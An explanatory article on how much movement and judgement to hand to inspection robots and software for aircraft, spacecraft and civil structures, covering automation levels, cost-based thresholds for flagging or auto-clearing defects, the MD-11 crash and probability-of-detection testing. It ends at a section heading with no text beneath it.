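# Human oversight and autonomy in the robotic inspection of aircraft, spacecraft, military equipment and civil structures

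## What an inspection decides and which parts a machine can take over

Robotic inspection means using a machine with sensors to examine a structure for damage. An inspection robot can be a drone, a crawler that grips a fuselage or a tank wall, a legged machine, a robot arm or a free-flying spacecraft. Airlines, armed forces, space agencies and the owners of bridges and power stations use such robots or are trying them out, because robots can get to places that people reach only slowly, expensively or at some risk. The robot collects pictures or measurements, and someone then has to decide whether the structure is sound. Software can now do part of that work too, so the people responsible for the structure have to decide how freely the robot may move and how much of the assessment to leave to software.

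### Why structures need inspecting

A metal part under repeated load can develop a crack at a rivet hole or a scratch, and every further load lengthens the crack a little. For a long time the growth has little effect. Once the crack reaches a length called the critical size, the remaining metal can no longer carry the load and the part breaks.

An inspection has to fall between the moment a crack becomes big enough to find and the moment it becomes critical. As an invented example, suppose inspectors can find a crack once it is 5 mm long, the part fails when the crack reaches 50 mm, and that growth takes 12,000 flights. Inspecting every 4,000 flights instead of every 12,000 gives three chances to find the crack instead of one. If a camera replaces the inspector and can only find cracks of 10 mm or longer, the useful period starts later, and inspections have to be more frequent to give the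 same number of chances.

Inspections go wrong in two ways. A miss is a defect that goes unreported, and a false call is a report of a defect where there is none. A miss uses up one of the chances to catch the defect, while a false call wastes time and sometimes a good part. *Deep learning in automated ultrasonic NDE* (Cantero-Chinchilla, Wilcox and Croxford, 2021) cites train derailments and engine failures that resulted from undetected flaws. Inspection is also limited in old airframes, where many small cracks can grow at once, each of them hard to find. Boeing's *AERO* (2012) reports that a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, limits the commercial use of older airplanes for this reason.

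### One lightning strike, from logbook to release

Many inspections follow a schedule, while others follow an event such as a lightning strike. Lightning strikes an airliner in service about once a year on average, according to *Lightning Strikes*, an Airbus article for operators. Manufacturers design the aircraft to finish the flight safely after a strike. The current usually enters at one extremity, such as the nose, and leaves at another, such as the tail. Because the aircraft keeps moving, the lightning channel can reattach further back and leave a row of burns along the fuselage. An inspection has to find any burn holes because they can lead to cracks or to a loss of cabin pressure (Sweers, Birch and Gokcen, 2012, in a Boeing article also titled *Lightning Strikes*).

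Planning starts with the logbook, where the crew records the lightning strike and anything odd that happened afterwards. Sweers and colleagues point out that pilots do not always notice a strike, so technicians sometimes find the burns first. On most Airbus types the maintenance staff can then choose how much to inspect. The standard inspection covers the entire surface. A quick release inspection covers only the areas that lightning hits most often, and if it finds no damage, the aircraft may make up to 50 or 200 more flights, depending on the type, before the full inspection. On some types a shorter check allows at most two flights to reach a base with enough people and equipment, but not if the crew heard a detonation or diverted the flight, or if anyone on board was injured. In 2012, by contrast, Boeing's engineers recommended the complete inspection before the next flight. Software can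 store the map of lightning zones and plan a camera path over them, but choosing the inspection takes a person who knows what the crew reported, what the hangar has available and what the manufacturer permits.

The next step is reaching the surface, usually with platforms and lifts. Drones save the most trouble at this step. Delta Air Lines began using them for lightning inspections in 2024 with the FAA's acceptance. *Industry first* (Richardson, 2024), the airline's own account, describes semi-autonomous drones that navigate around the aircraft and take images without manual input from a pilot. But a drone does not do the whole job, since even the shortest Airbus check includes looking at the air data probes from touching distance and carrying out operational tests of the flight controls.

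Recording is the step that suits machines best, since a drone can photograph the same panel from the same distance every time. The Iris GVI drone, from the French company Donecle, takes up to 600 photographs in a grid over the aircraft, according to AviationPros' *AkzoNobel Highlights New Drone-Based Inspection Tool for Aircraft Paint Maintenance*. GVI stands for general visual inspection, a check for obvious damage that people traditionally make by eye from within touching distance. Airlines are still checking whether photographs are as good as looking from that close. Japan Airlines is comparing Donecle's images with the results of conventional inspections in its own hangars, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Les drones d’inspection de Donecle s’essaient à la flotte de Japan Airlines* (2026).

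Then a person or a machine must distinguish damage from dirt, old repairs and worn paint. Software can highlight suspicious places. Jet Aviation's *AI Drone Inspections for Aircraft Maintenance* advertises a service in which software identifies anomalies down to 1 mm², by the company's own figure, and an inspector validates the analysis. A technician also knows how lightning behaves. If there is an entry point, there should be an exit point, so a technician who has found only one keeps looking for the other, including in zones where strikes rarely attach.

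A camera checking for lightning damage also relies on what is visible, as a human inspector does. *Post Lightning Strike Inspection* (2019) describes the manuals' inspections as broad and dependent on visible damage alone. It recommends tracing the current's path with a magnetometer, because a strike magnetises steel parts along the way. In CompositesWorld's *After lightning strikes*, repair instructor Paul Knudsen makes a similar point about composites, saying that technicians have to look for pinholes as well as entry and exit points, and that the damage can look different from what it is.

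Measuring establishes how large and how deep the damage is. A photograph is often not enough for this, because the layers of a composite panel can separate under a surface that looks fine. Sweers and colleagues recommend a tap test or instruments instead. The instruments are those of nondestructive evaluation (NDE), which examines a part without damaging it, using methods such as ultrasound, eddy current and X-ray. In DVIDS's *Aircraft integrity*, a US Air Force inspector describes using ultrasound to find hidden cracks in metal and a fluorescent dye to make tiny defects glow. Robots can do some measuring by contact. Donecle's Iris CMX drone touches the aircraft with a sensor that reads paint thickness, colour and gloss, and technicians use the readings to decide when to repaint. Paint is a low-risk place to start, because a bad reading leads at worst to repainting too early or too late.

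Once a defect has been measured, someone decides its disposition, which means choosing whether to accept it as it is, repair it, or reject the part. For an airliner, this involves comparing the damage with the limits in the structural repair manual. If the damage exceeds those limits, the mechanic no longer has the authority to decide, and the operator must get repair instructions from Airbus or from a design organisation with European approval. A computer can easily compare a depth with a limit in a table, but it is harder to be sure that the table applies to that type of damage in that location.

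The last step is release to service, in which an authorised person or body formally returns the aircraft to use. Aviation rules determine who may do this. Software can compile the report, but at Delta trained technicians and inspectors evaluate the drone's images and assess airworthiness before the aircraft flies again, according to AviTrader.

### Freedom to move and freedom to judge

In robotic inspection, "autonomous" can refer to movement or to judgement. A robot has autonomy of movement if it can choose and follow its path without a person's command. A system has autonomy of judgement if it can decide, without a person, whether damage is present and acceptable. Delta's drone has considerable autonomy of movement but no autonomy of judgement. Le Journal de l'Aviation calls the drones at Japan Airlines entirely autonomous, but this describes only how they fly and leaves open who decides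 whether a dent matters.

Conversely, a station that stays in one place can pass or reject parts automatically. Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues mention mass-production lines that fully automate the ultrasonic testing of simple parts with precisely known geometry. Other projects combine autonomous movement with automated assessment, using a separate product for each. *Autonomous Inspection* (Ransick, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) describes pairing Proxim's autonomous inspection technology with Boeing's damage-detection software on the C-17, a US military transport. The pairing covers damage detection, but not the decision that an aircraft may fly with the damage.

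Moving and judging should be considered separately because they fail differently. People in the hangar notice when a drone flies badly and hits something, but a system that judges badly may miss a crack that stays unknown until a later inspection finds it or the part breaks. Danger to people at the site is a reason to let the robot move on its own, while the risk that a structural failure would kill people is a reason for caution about letting it judge.

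Movement and judgement are harder to separate in the robots that Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues discuss, which plan their scanning path from the data they have just collected and could decide when to stop measuring. A robot that skips the rest of a panel because the first readings looked clean has made a small judgement about the panel as well as choosing where to move.

### Describing how much is automatic

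The standard way to divide an automated system into functions comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers choose a level of automation for each function separately, on a scale from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything.

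In the lightning example, reaching and recording count as gathering, detecting and measuring as analysis, the disposition as the decision, and repair and release as action. Delta's arrangement has high automation for gathering and little or none for the other three. Jet Aviation's is similar, except that software does part of the analysis. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes human work and does not simply replace it. In drone inspection, for example, a technician who used to walk around an aircraft with a torch now sits and looks through hundreds of photographs, and can make different mistakes.

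The scheme is better at describing a system than at predicting what its users will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with the researcher David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real-life observation. A designer can use the four functions to state what is automatic, but needs a trial to find out how well people perform with the system.

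A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot complete a decision until a person acts, for instance by confirming each finding. A human is "on the loop" when the system decides and proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can step in. The same inspection can use both. For example, an operator who watches a drone fly its programmed path and can halt it is on the loop for movement, while the inspector who must then rule on every mark in the images is in the loop for judgement.

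Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues proposed a single five-level scale for NDE after discussions with companies in aerospace, nuclear power, renewable energy, and oil and gas.

| Level | Who examines the data | Who decides | Who designs the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, classical NDE | Person, with basic equipment | Person | Person |
| 1, operator assistance | Person, with software that cleans up or displays the data | Person | Person |
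| 2, partial automation | Person and system | Person and system; the system may, for example, accept a part when it is highly confident | Person |
| 3, operational automation | System | System, under a person who supervises and can override | Person |
| 4, full automation | System | System | System |

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 deserves the most attention. At Level 1 a person still examines all the data, at least in principle, but at Level 2 the system can begin to clear parts automatically, and no person checks those parts for defects it missed. Level 3 puts the person on the loop, supervising the system and able to override it. The supervisor has to know when to override, so Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues require a Level 3 system to raise a flag when the data fall outside the conditions it was trained for. Level 4 needs almost perfect accuracy across all materials, defects and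 environments, and in 2021 they regarded it as aspirational.

At that time they placed most industrial practice at Level 1, and all the research they reviewed on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind modern image recognition, at Levels 1 and 2. The software has improved since then, but better software alone does not meet all of their conditions. These include a defined range of use, measured performance across that range (for example, the probability of detecting defects), and a record that lets an auditor trace each result.

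The ladder's levels depend mostly on how data is handled. A drone that flies itself around an airliner and passes its photographs to an inspector would be at Level 1 at best, alongside a handheld ultrasonic probe. The four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues describe robots more fully.

### How engine inspectors reach a disposition

A field study at an engine overhaul plant in Canada shows why comparing a defect with a limit is harder to automate than it sounds. Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto (2021), in *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design*, studied the plant's inspectors for a project that aims to automate the inspection of turbine disks, turbine shafts and fan blades. They spent 43 hours observing and interviewing about a dozen inspectors and running staged experiments with them. In the experiments, two experienced inspectors recorded every defect on four fan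 blades and a shaft, and in other sessions experienced inspectors examined the same parts while thinking aloud.

The limits refer to depth, length and width, but they differ by type of defect, so the inspector has to classify the damage first. Of two defects with the same depth and width, one may be repairable and the other not. A nick and a dent can look much alike, but a nick pushes material up around its edge and a dent usually does not. Inspectors often tell them apart by feeling for the raised edge with a finger or a stylus. A system that has only photographs would need other data, such as a 3D scan, to make that distinction.

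The decision also depends on where the defect is. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) describes a defect that is acceptable in one zone of a fan blade and unacceptable in another. The part's history matters too, because polishing out a defect removes metal, the part must not become too thin, and the rules allow some repairs only once or twice. Inspectors also check whether a repair already planned for the part will remove the new defect, which saves metal and time.

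Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto (2021), in *Extending System Performance Past the Boundaries of Technical Maturity*, counted 18 such variables and published five of them. Only three inspectors ranked their importance, rating size, location and repair restrictions "very high" and the type of defect "high".

The project team then divided the job by function. They assigned the machine measurement and the count of repairs that each area still allows, which the inspector validates. Detection and classification were shared, since the system had trouble with some combinations, such as erosion on an edge, and would need to show an "unknown" alert for defects it could not classify. People kept the task of checking that the paperwork matches the physical part and, because of the safety stakes, the final decision on every part. This division was a design on paper, so it does not show how well the combination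 performs. It is consistent with a 2019 review by Agnisarman and colleagues, which Cabour and colleagues cite, where the automated systems supported searching and sometimes classifying but never the decision.

Inspectors have to use the most judgement on borderline defects. If the gauge is worn, a defect that measures close to the limit could be on either side of it, and the inspector may send the part away for a more accurate measurement, especially when the damage is in a critical area. A better instrument narrows the range of doubtful readings, but every instrument has some error, so Cabour and colleagues seem too optimistic in expecting automatic measurement to remove this problem. If the limit is 0.50 mm and the reading is 0.48 mm with an error of 0.05 mm either way (invented figures again), the true depth may still be over the limit, and someone has to decide in advance what the system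 does with such a reading.

A defect can also turn up in a zone that the standards do not clearly define. The inspectors call this a gray area and must reject the part, but a rejected part is not necessarily scrapped. The case goes to the Material Review Board, a committee of experts who are usually former inspectors or quality technicians. The board also handles defects over the limits and cases with too little information. It looks into the part's history, contacts the manufacturer, asks for laboratory analyses and sends the inspector new instructions.

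A machine could easily follow the gray-area rule, since it only has to refuse to decide. The decision would then fall to the board, whose procedures are expensive and slow and can hold up the whole plant. Inspectors know this and have found ways to avoid those procedures. They ask colleagues how similar cases turned out, remove a small defect with sandpaper, or walk over to the board's desks on the shop floor and ask, without filing a report. A system that files a formal report for every doubtful defect has none of these shortcuts, so unless its designers provide a substitute, automating the inspection could leave the board with more cases than before.

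## Working out what each kind of error costs

The number of doubtful defects a system should send to a review board depends on the cost of missing a real defect and the cost of reporting a false one. If a missed crack costs a thousand times as much as a needless report, the board should expect many needless reports. Engineers were comparing these costs long before drones. *Cost-risk optimization of nondestructive inspection level*, an early technical report from the firm Failure Analysis Associates, describes a way to find the inspection level with the lowest total cost. The method includes the costs of both rejecting sound material and accepting defective material, which the design methods of the time did not.

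The same comparison works for software that reads photographs, but it has to include more harms, such as damage the robot does to the structure and injuries to people who inspect on site.

### Which costs grow with value and which with hazard

Below, "hazard" means danger, such as a fall or radiation, to the people who would inspect on site if a robot did not. Danger to passengers or neighbours if the structure fails is part of the cost of a miss.

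| Cost | Rises with the asset's value? | Rises with hazard at the site? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss | Yes | No | Until the part fails |
| A false call (grounding, needless repair) | Yes | Somewhat, if people must go and check | Mostly, but not the metal a repair removes |
| Damage done by the robot | Yes | Only if the site is also harder to navigate | Depends on the asset |
| Delay | Yes | Yes, if access needs a shutdown | No, but usually bounded |
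| Time spent reviewing data | No | No | No, but small |
| Harm to people sent to inspect | No | Yes | Often not |

The cost of a miss is an average, because many missed cracks do no harm. It equals the chance that the missed defect leads to a failure, multiplied by the cost of that failure. If one missed crack in 1,000 led to a $1 billion accident (invented figures), a miss would cost $1 million on average.

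A failure can also do harm well beyond the loss of the asset. In November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo jet lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). It also led to the grounding of every MD-11 in the world, and UPS retired all 26 of its own.

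False calls can lead to repairs that do harm, although they seem less serious than missed defects and some engineers have treated them as having no cost. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) traces this view to early work on aircraft cracks, which presumed that an unnecessary repair could only make a structure more reliable. That presumption is doubtful, because repair work can itself cause damage, and at the engine plant that Cabour and colleagues studied, each polishing shortened the life of the part. In 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people, after maintenance workers had damaged it by misusing a forklift to reattach an engine (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The authorities then grounded 274 DC-10s worldwide. That engine may not have been removed because of a false call, but a needless repair exposes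 an aircraft to the same kind of accident.

The average cost of collisions depends on the asset as much as on how often the robot hits it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone hits the asset it is inspecting once in 10,000 flights. If a collision does $200,000 of damage to an airliner, the average cost is $20 a flight. If it destroys a $500 million satellite, the average cost is $50,000 a flight. The high value of an asset is therefore a reason to restrict how freely a robot moves near it.

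For structures that last many decades, the timing of a cost also matters. *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) adds up inspection costs, repair costs and the risk of failure over a structure's life, and discounts each according to how far in the future it falls. At an illustrative rate of 5% a year, a $1 million failure 20 years from now counts as about $377,000 today. Discounting matters far more for a bridge than for an aircraft due back in the hangar in two years.

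### When to report a defect

Suppose software estimates a probability p that a location contains a defect. If the system reports the location, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the average cost of error is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false call. If it does not report the location, the average cost of error is p × C_miss. Reporting is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

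and rearranging this gives the reporting rule:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general threshold for any choice between two classes. When the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a false call costs $20,000 and a miss costs $1 million (also invented figures), it drops to about 2%. A system at that threshold will report some locations that are 98% likely to be sound. An inspector who receives these reports may well conclude that the software is useless, even though reporting those locations minimizes the expected cost.

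Different parts of a structure can have different thresholds. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that when costs vary between records, each record can have its own threshold. This would suit a fan blade with stricter limits in one zone than another.

All the costs must be measured from the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong. Elkan's example is a widely used set of German credit data, whose cost table lists no cost for refusing a bad customer and 1 unit of lost profit for refusing a good one. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever applied, so the two entries should be equal. The same mistake in inspection is to count the full price of the eventual repair as the cost of a miss. The crack would have needed repair even if someone had found it in time, so C_miss should include only the extra cost of not finding it.

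A more serious difficulty is that p has to be a real probability. Many classifiers rank images correctly from least to most suspicious, but their scores do not match how often damage is present. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that such scores are not enough for a threshold based on costs.

Engineers often train inspection software on a set with far more damage than occurs in service, because real damage is rare, and this can make the software's scores much too high. Suppose half the training photographs show damage but only one in 1,000 does in service, and the software rates a photograph 90% likely to show damage. Elkan's correction for the change in base rate lowers that to about 0.9%, so with a reporting threshold of 2%, the system should not report the photograph. The correction assumes that damaged and sound surfaces look the same in service as in training, which may not hold if an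 aircraft is dirty or the lighting is different.

The alternative to theory is to try many thresholds on inspections where the answer is known, then keep the one whose errors cost the least. This requires a large collection of known defects, as does measuring the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a defect of a given type and size.

### When nobody needs to look

Whether to clear an image automatically depends on what a human look at it would achieve. Let r be the cost of the look and POD_human the chance that the reviewer finds a defect that is there. The look then saves p × POD_human × C_miss on average. It is worth skipping only if that saving is less than r, which gives the clearance rule:

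p < r / (POD_human × C_miss)

The rule ignores the reviewer's own false calls. If reviewers wrongly flagged one clean image in 100, and each wrong flag cost $500 to resolve, every look would cost an extra $5 on average. For a look that costs $0.70 in wages, that would make the limit about eight times as high. The rule therefore leans towards too much human review, which is safer than too little.

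The rule is based on the value of information, the idea that an inspection is worth paying for only if it could change what somebody does. Bismut and Straub give the example of an imaginary structure where a repair costs 1 unit and a failure costs 800. Without an inspection, leaving the structure alone has an expected cost of 0.94 and repairing it 1.08, so the owner does nothing. An inspection lowers the expected cost to 0.65 if the owner makes full use of the readings, so it is worth up to 0.29. With a poorly chosen detection threshold, the same instrument is worth 0.24. If the owner knows only how the readings relate to damage above or below one badly chosen size, its value falls to 0.03. *Optimizing NDI sensitivity* warns that a badly applied inspection can even raise total costs significantly.

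Researchers in structural health monitoring, which uses permanent sensors on a structure, apply the same test to decide whether to send out an engineer. Hughes, Bull and colleagues (2022), in *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, call for an inspection whenever the expected value of knowing the structure's true condition exceeds the cost of inspecting it. *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM* (2023) explains that this happens only when the classifier's output is uncertain enough to leave the best action in doubt. The clearance rule is a version of this test for a reviewer who is sometimes wrong.

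Hughes and colleagues also found a drawback in their method. The engineer's findings become new training data, but the engineer inspects only where the information looks valuable, so the data misrepresent the structure. In earlier algorithms, this made decisions worse in the later stages of learning. Other types of classifier performed much better in their tests, which used synthetic data and measurements from the Z24 bridge. Automatic clearance can distort training data in the same way, because nobody labels the images that the software has cleared.

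### How value and hazard change the answer

In an invented example, an image takes a reviewer 25 seconds to check, which costs about $0.70 at $100 an hour, and the reviewer finds 70% of defects. The 70% is plausible, since Cabour and colleagues cite an error rate of 20% to 30% for human visual inspection.

| Human check | Cost of the check | Cost of a miss | Clear automatically if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
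| Look at an image | $0.70 | $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Look at an image | $0.70 | $1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Send a person to the site | $5,000 | $1 million | About 0.7%, or 1 in 140 |

Raising the cost of a miss a hundredfold makes the limit a hundred times stricter. Showing that software can reliably pick out images with less than a one-in-a-million chance of a defect would take an enormous test, but a person could look at all 600 photographs of an airliner for about $420. For a valuable asset, saving that sum hardly seems worth the risk unless the reviewers are overloaded or there are vastly more images.

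In the third row a miss still costs $1 million, but the limit is about 7,000 times as high because the human check now costs $5,000, which could cover scaffolding, protective equipment and an allowance for injuries. Danger at the site doesn't by itself justify letting the machine do the judging. Once a robot has brought back the images, a person can look at them from an office for $0.70, which brings the limit back to one in a million.

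Hazard is a strong reason to send a robot, but it justifies letting the robot judge the data only where people cannot review it remotely or in time. A crawler in a steel tank with no data link may have to decide, before it leaves, whether to scan a mark again. Most structural damage allows more time for review. A drone must react within a fraction of a second to avoid a wall, but a crack that takes thousands of flights to grow leaves time for a person to examine the photographs.

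Sometimes the images are inconclusive and only a hands-on inspection would settle the question. In that case the 0.7% limit does apply, because the next human check costs $5,000. The person at the screen can still decide whether to send somebody, using the software's estimate as one piece of evidence.

### What repeat inspections are worth

Another inspection usually follows, so a missed defect can often still be found. If each inspection finds 70% of defects and the inspections are independent, three of them will together miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

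The clearance limit depends on whether later inspections could catch a missed defect. Suppose a miss costs $1 million if no later inspection catches it, and two more independent inspections will take place before the part could fail. Only 9% of missed defects would get past both, so the average cost of a miss drops to $90,000 and the limit loosens from one in a million to about one in 90,000.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the same cause hides defects from every look, three looks are no better than one, and up to 30% of defects stay hidden. Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose 10% of cracks are where the camera can never see them, and each look finds about 78% of the rest. A single look still finds 70% of all cracks, but three looks miss 11%, about four times the figure for independent looks. Software makes this worse when the same program examines the same angles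 every time. Crack growth helps, because bigger cracks are usually easier to find, but only if the crack grows somewhere visible.

The MD-11's engine mount contained a bearing with an outer ring, called the race, held between two metal lugs. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that fatigue cracks had started on the inside surface of the race. Boeing had told operators to check whether the race was sticking out beyond the lugs. The race can stick out only after it has cracked all the way round and the two halves have moved apart, so no number of these checks would have found the cracks while they were still growing. A drone photographing the mount from outside would also have missed them at that stage.

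Aviation Week reports that in 2007 Boeing was relying on two kinds of visual inspection, each due every 60 months on alternating schedules, so that a mechanic would look at the mount every 30 months and find any problem. FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet* reports that UPS had last inspected the mount visually in October 2021, on a 72-month interval. When UPS checked its 26 aircraft after the crash, it found fractured races on three.

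### Ranking parts by risk

Few owners can inspect everything closely, so many use risk-based inspection. They estimate each part's risk, which is the probability of failure multiplied by its consequence, and inspect the riskiest parts first or most often. Suppose one weld has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year, and its failure would cost $100,000, so its risk is $100. Another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, but its failure would cost $50 million, so its risk is $500. The owner inspects the second weld first, although it is much less likely to fail. Bismut and Straub note that for very reliable structures, choosing the time and place of inspections in this way can save a lot of money.

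A risk ranking can be badly wrong if the consequence is misestimated. In 2007 a maintenance company found an MD-11 with a fractured race and a crack in one of the lugs. Boeing's safety review board classed the problem as "not a safety issue", because its analysis showed that if one lug failed the other would hold. In the 2025 crash both lugs broke. An FAA adviser told the investigators' hearing in May 2026 that information about the cracked lug had never entered Boeing's process for reporting hazards to the regulator.

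The evidence on probability was incomplete too. Investigators found ten other failures of these bearings in service. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. Better reporting alone might not have changed the ranking, because if the consequence is close to zero, so is the risk, however often the part fails. Inspection software has the same weakness, since it can estimate p very well and still use a threshold based on someone else's mistaken value for C_miss.

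### A proposal to match oversight to sectors

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) offers a way to choose human oversight without calculating costs. It describes four modes for infrastructure that uses robots and AI. Two are the familiar in-the-loop and on-the-loop modes. In the third, the person is out of the loop and the system runs within preset safety constraints. In the fourth, people are "in command", meaning they set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which the system must hand a decision to them.

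For robots that inspect pipes, tunnels, dams and undersea cables, the proposal recommends a person on the loop for routine inspection and in the loop when a decision to intervene affects safety or service. For robots in space and other harsh environments, it recommends full automation or a person on the loop for routine work, with people in command of strategic choices.

The proposal's sectors are too broad for the cost model. A robot inspecting a storm drain is in the same row as one inspecting a dam, but a miss at the dam could easily cost a hundred times as much, which would make the clearance limit a hundred times stricter.

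Putting a person on the loop for routine inspection also does little to prevent misses, because a wrongly cleared image gives the supervisor nothing to react to. Unless someone also checks a sample of the cleared images, having a supervisor who can override the system is hardly safer than having none.

The recommendation for space does not distinguish between steering a spacecraft and judging what its photographs show. Sharma and Pursiainen rightly mention communication delays, which can require a spacecraft to steer itself. But people on the ground usually have time to examine a photograph of a damaged panel. Sharma and Pursiainen also note that little can be recovered after a failure, which is a reason for human review.

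Sharma and Pursiainen say that one system may combine several modes or switch between them by function. Their criteria include the consequences of error and the time available to respond, both of which matter in the cost model. But the paper is conceptual and contains no cost figures or trial, so an owner could not use it to work out where a person on the loop should become a person in the loop. The most useful mode for inspection is probably "in command". Sharma and Pursiainen intend it mainly for crises, but a routine inspection also needs somebody to set safety limits in advance.

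### Deaths and disasters that resist pricing

Many people will object to assigning these costs at all, because a death can't be treated as a very large repair bill, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no record from which to estimate its probability or cost. Elkan notes that costs can be measured in units other than money, such as lost time or the severity of an illness. That helps only a little, because someone still has to decide how many grounded aircraft are as bad as one death.

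Any clearance limit implies a cost for a miss, even if the operator never states one. With the review cost and POD used above, an operator that clears images at a limit of one in 100,000 is acting as if a miss costs $100,000. If the operator thinks a miss would cost much more than that, its limit is too high.

A better answer to the objection is to set safety limits before comparing costs. Suppose a regulator allows automatic clearance to miss at most one defect per 10,000 aircraft inspections, and each inspection produces 600 photographs. The average chance of a defect in a cleared photograph must then be at most one in 6 million. The cost rule would have allowed one in a million, so the stricter safety limit applies. Costs can still decide between arrangements that meet the limit, but saving reviewers' time cannot justify exceeding it.

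AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks*, part of a handbook on damage tolerance, explains that engineers base their analysis on the largest crack an inspection might miss, even though the methods can find much smaller ones. In the nuclear industry, according to Bismut and Straub, standards fix the time between inspections and assume that the operator repairs every defect it finds. The industry treats false alarms as negligible compared with safe operation. That approach is harder to afford for bridges, because needless repairs are expensive and their cost varies greatly with how easy the structure is to reach. Sharma and Pursiainen write that, under the EU's AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems includes, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

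Limits set in advance still depend on somebody's analysis. The MD-11's lugs were originally due for their first detailed nondestructive inspection at 19,900 cycles, a cycle being roughly one flight. In 2014 Boeing applied to raise the limit to 29,260 cycles, based on a fatigue-life calculation, and the FAA agreed. The UPS aircraft crashed after 21,043 cycles, about 1,100 past the original limit but before the new one.

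## Measuring how reliably people and machines find defects

Inspection intervals and clearance limits both depend on how often an inspection finds existing damage. The 70% in the clearance example was a general figure for visual inspection, but an owner needs a figure for a particular method and kind of damage. Engineers measure this by giving inspectors or machines specimens with known defects and counting how many they find.

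### The POD curve

Large cracks are easier to find than small ones, so a detection rate means little unless the crack size is given. A probability of detection (POD) curve shows the chance of detection at each size. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), usually called MIL-HDBK-1823A, is a widely used guide to measuring POD curves. It is guidance only, and its foreword states that a contractor need not comply if it is cited as a requirement.

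AFGROW explains that the test should imitate the real inspection as closely as possible, on specimens with cracks of known size and location. The sizes should cover the range where the curve is rising, since cracks that everybody finds or nobody finds reveal little about its shape. Each result is either a hit or miss, or the strength of a signal, such as the voltage from an eddy current probe. The analyst then fits a curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the observed results most probable. For hits and misses, a common choice is

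POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a50 / a)^k)

where a is the crack length, a50 is the length that inspectors find half the time, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. With a50 = 2 mm and k = 2.4 (invented values), it gives:

| Crack length | POD |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 16% |
| 2 mm | 50% |
| 3 mm | 73% |
| 5 mm | 90% |
| 10 mm | 98% |

In this example, the estimated crack length with a 90% POD, called a90, is 5 mm. The estimate comes from a limited number of cracks, so the true a90 may be larger. The analyst therefore calculates an upper 95% confidence limit, called a90/95, which might be 6.5 mm. If engineers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the a90/95 values would be at least as large as the true a90. Testing more cracks would usually bring a90/95 closer to 5 mm, even if the inspection itself did not improve.

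NASA sets standard flaw sizes for inspecting fracture-critical hardware. It expects most properly trained and certified inspectors to achieve at least a 90% probability of detection (POD), with 95% confidence, for flaws of the standard size. This is stricter than expecting a 90% average across inspectors, which could include some who miss many flaws.

An inspection can miss cracks larger than a90/95. In the table, inspections miss about one 10 mm crack in 50.

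### Twenty-nine finds in a row

A simpler test uses flaws of one size and doesn't need a POD curve. Finding 29 out of 29 flaws demonstrates a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence. If the true POD were exactly 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9^29, or about 0.047, and a lower POD would make it smaller. An inspection with a POD below 90% therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing. A test with 28 flaws is slightly too small, because the chance would be 0.052. Demonstrating the same POD with the same confidence takes 46 flaws if the inspector misses one, and 61 if the inspector misses two.

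The test often fails good inspections. An inspection with a true POD of 95% passes only 23% of the time, and even one with a true POD of 99% fails one time in four. Retesting after a failure weakens the evidence, because an inspection with a true POD of 90% has a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The rules for retesting should therefore be set before the first result comes in.

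An inspector who marks every specimen as cracked also scores 29 out of 29, so the test needs clean specimens too. Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, a guide to software for the handbook's methods, includes curves showing the trade-off between detection and noise. With a lower signal threshold, an inspection finds more cracks but also reports more sound metal as cracked. A POD is therefore incomplete without a false-call rate. A false-call rate of 1% per photograph means about six false calls on an airliner with 600 photographs. A test with no false calls on 29 clean specimens shows only that the rate is probably below 10%, which could still mean almost 60 false calls per aircraft.

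According to AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, the number of cracks in a test depends in practice more on the cost of making and measuring specimens than on the precision engineers would like. A test with few specimens can produce a curve that looks reasonable, but it can also produce a totally unacceptable one.

### How well people find cracks

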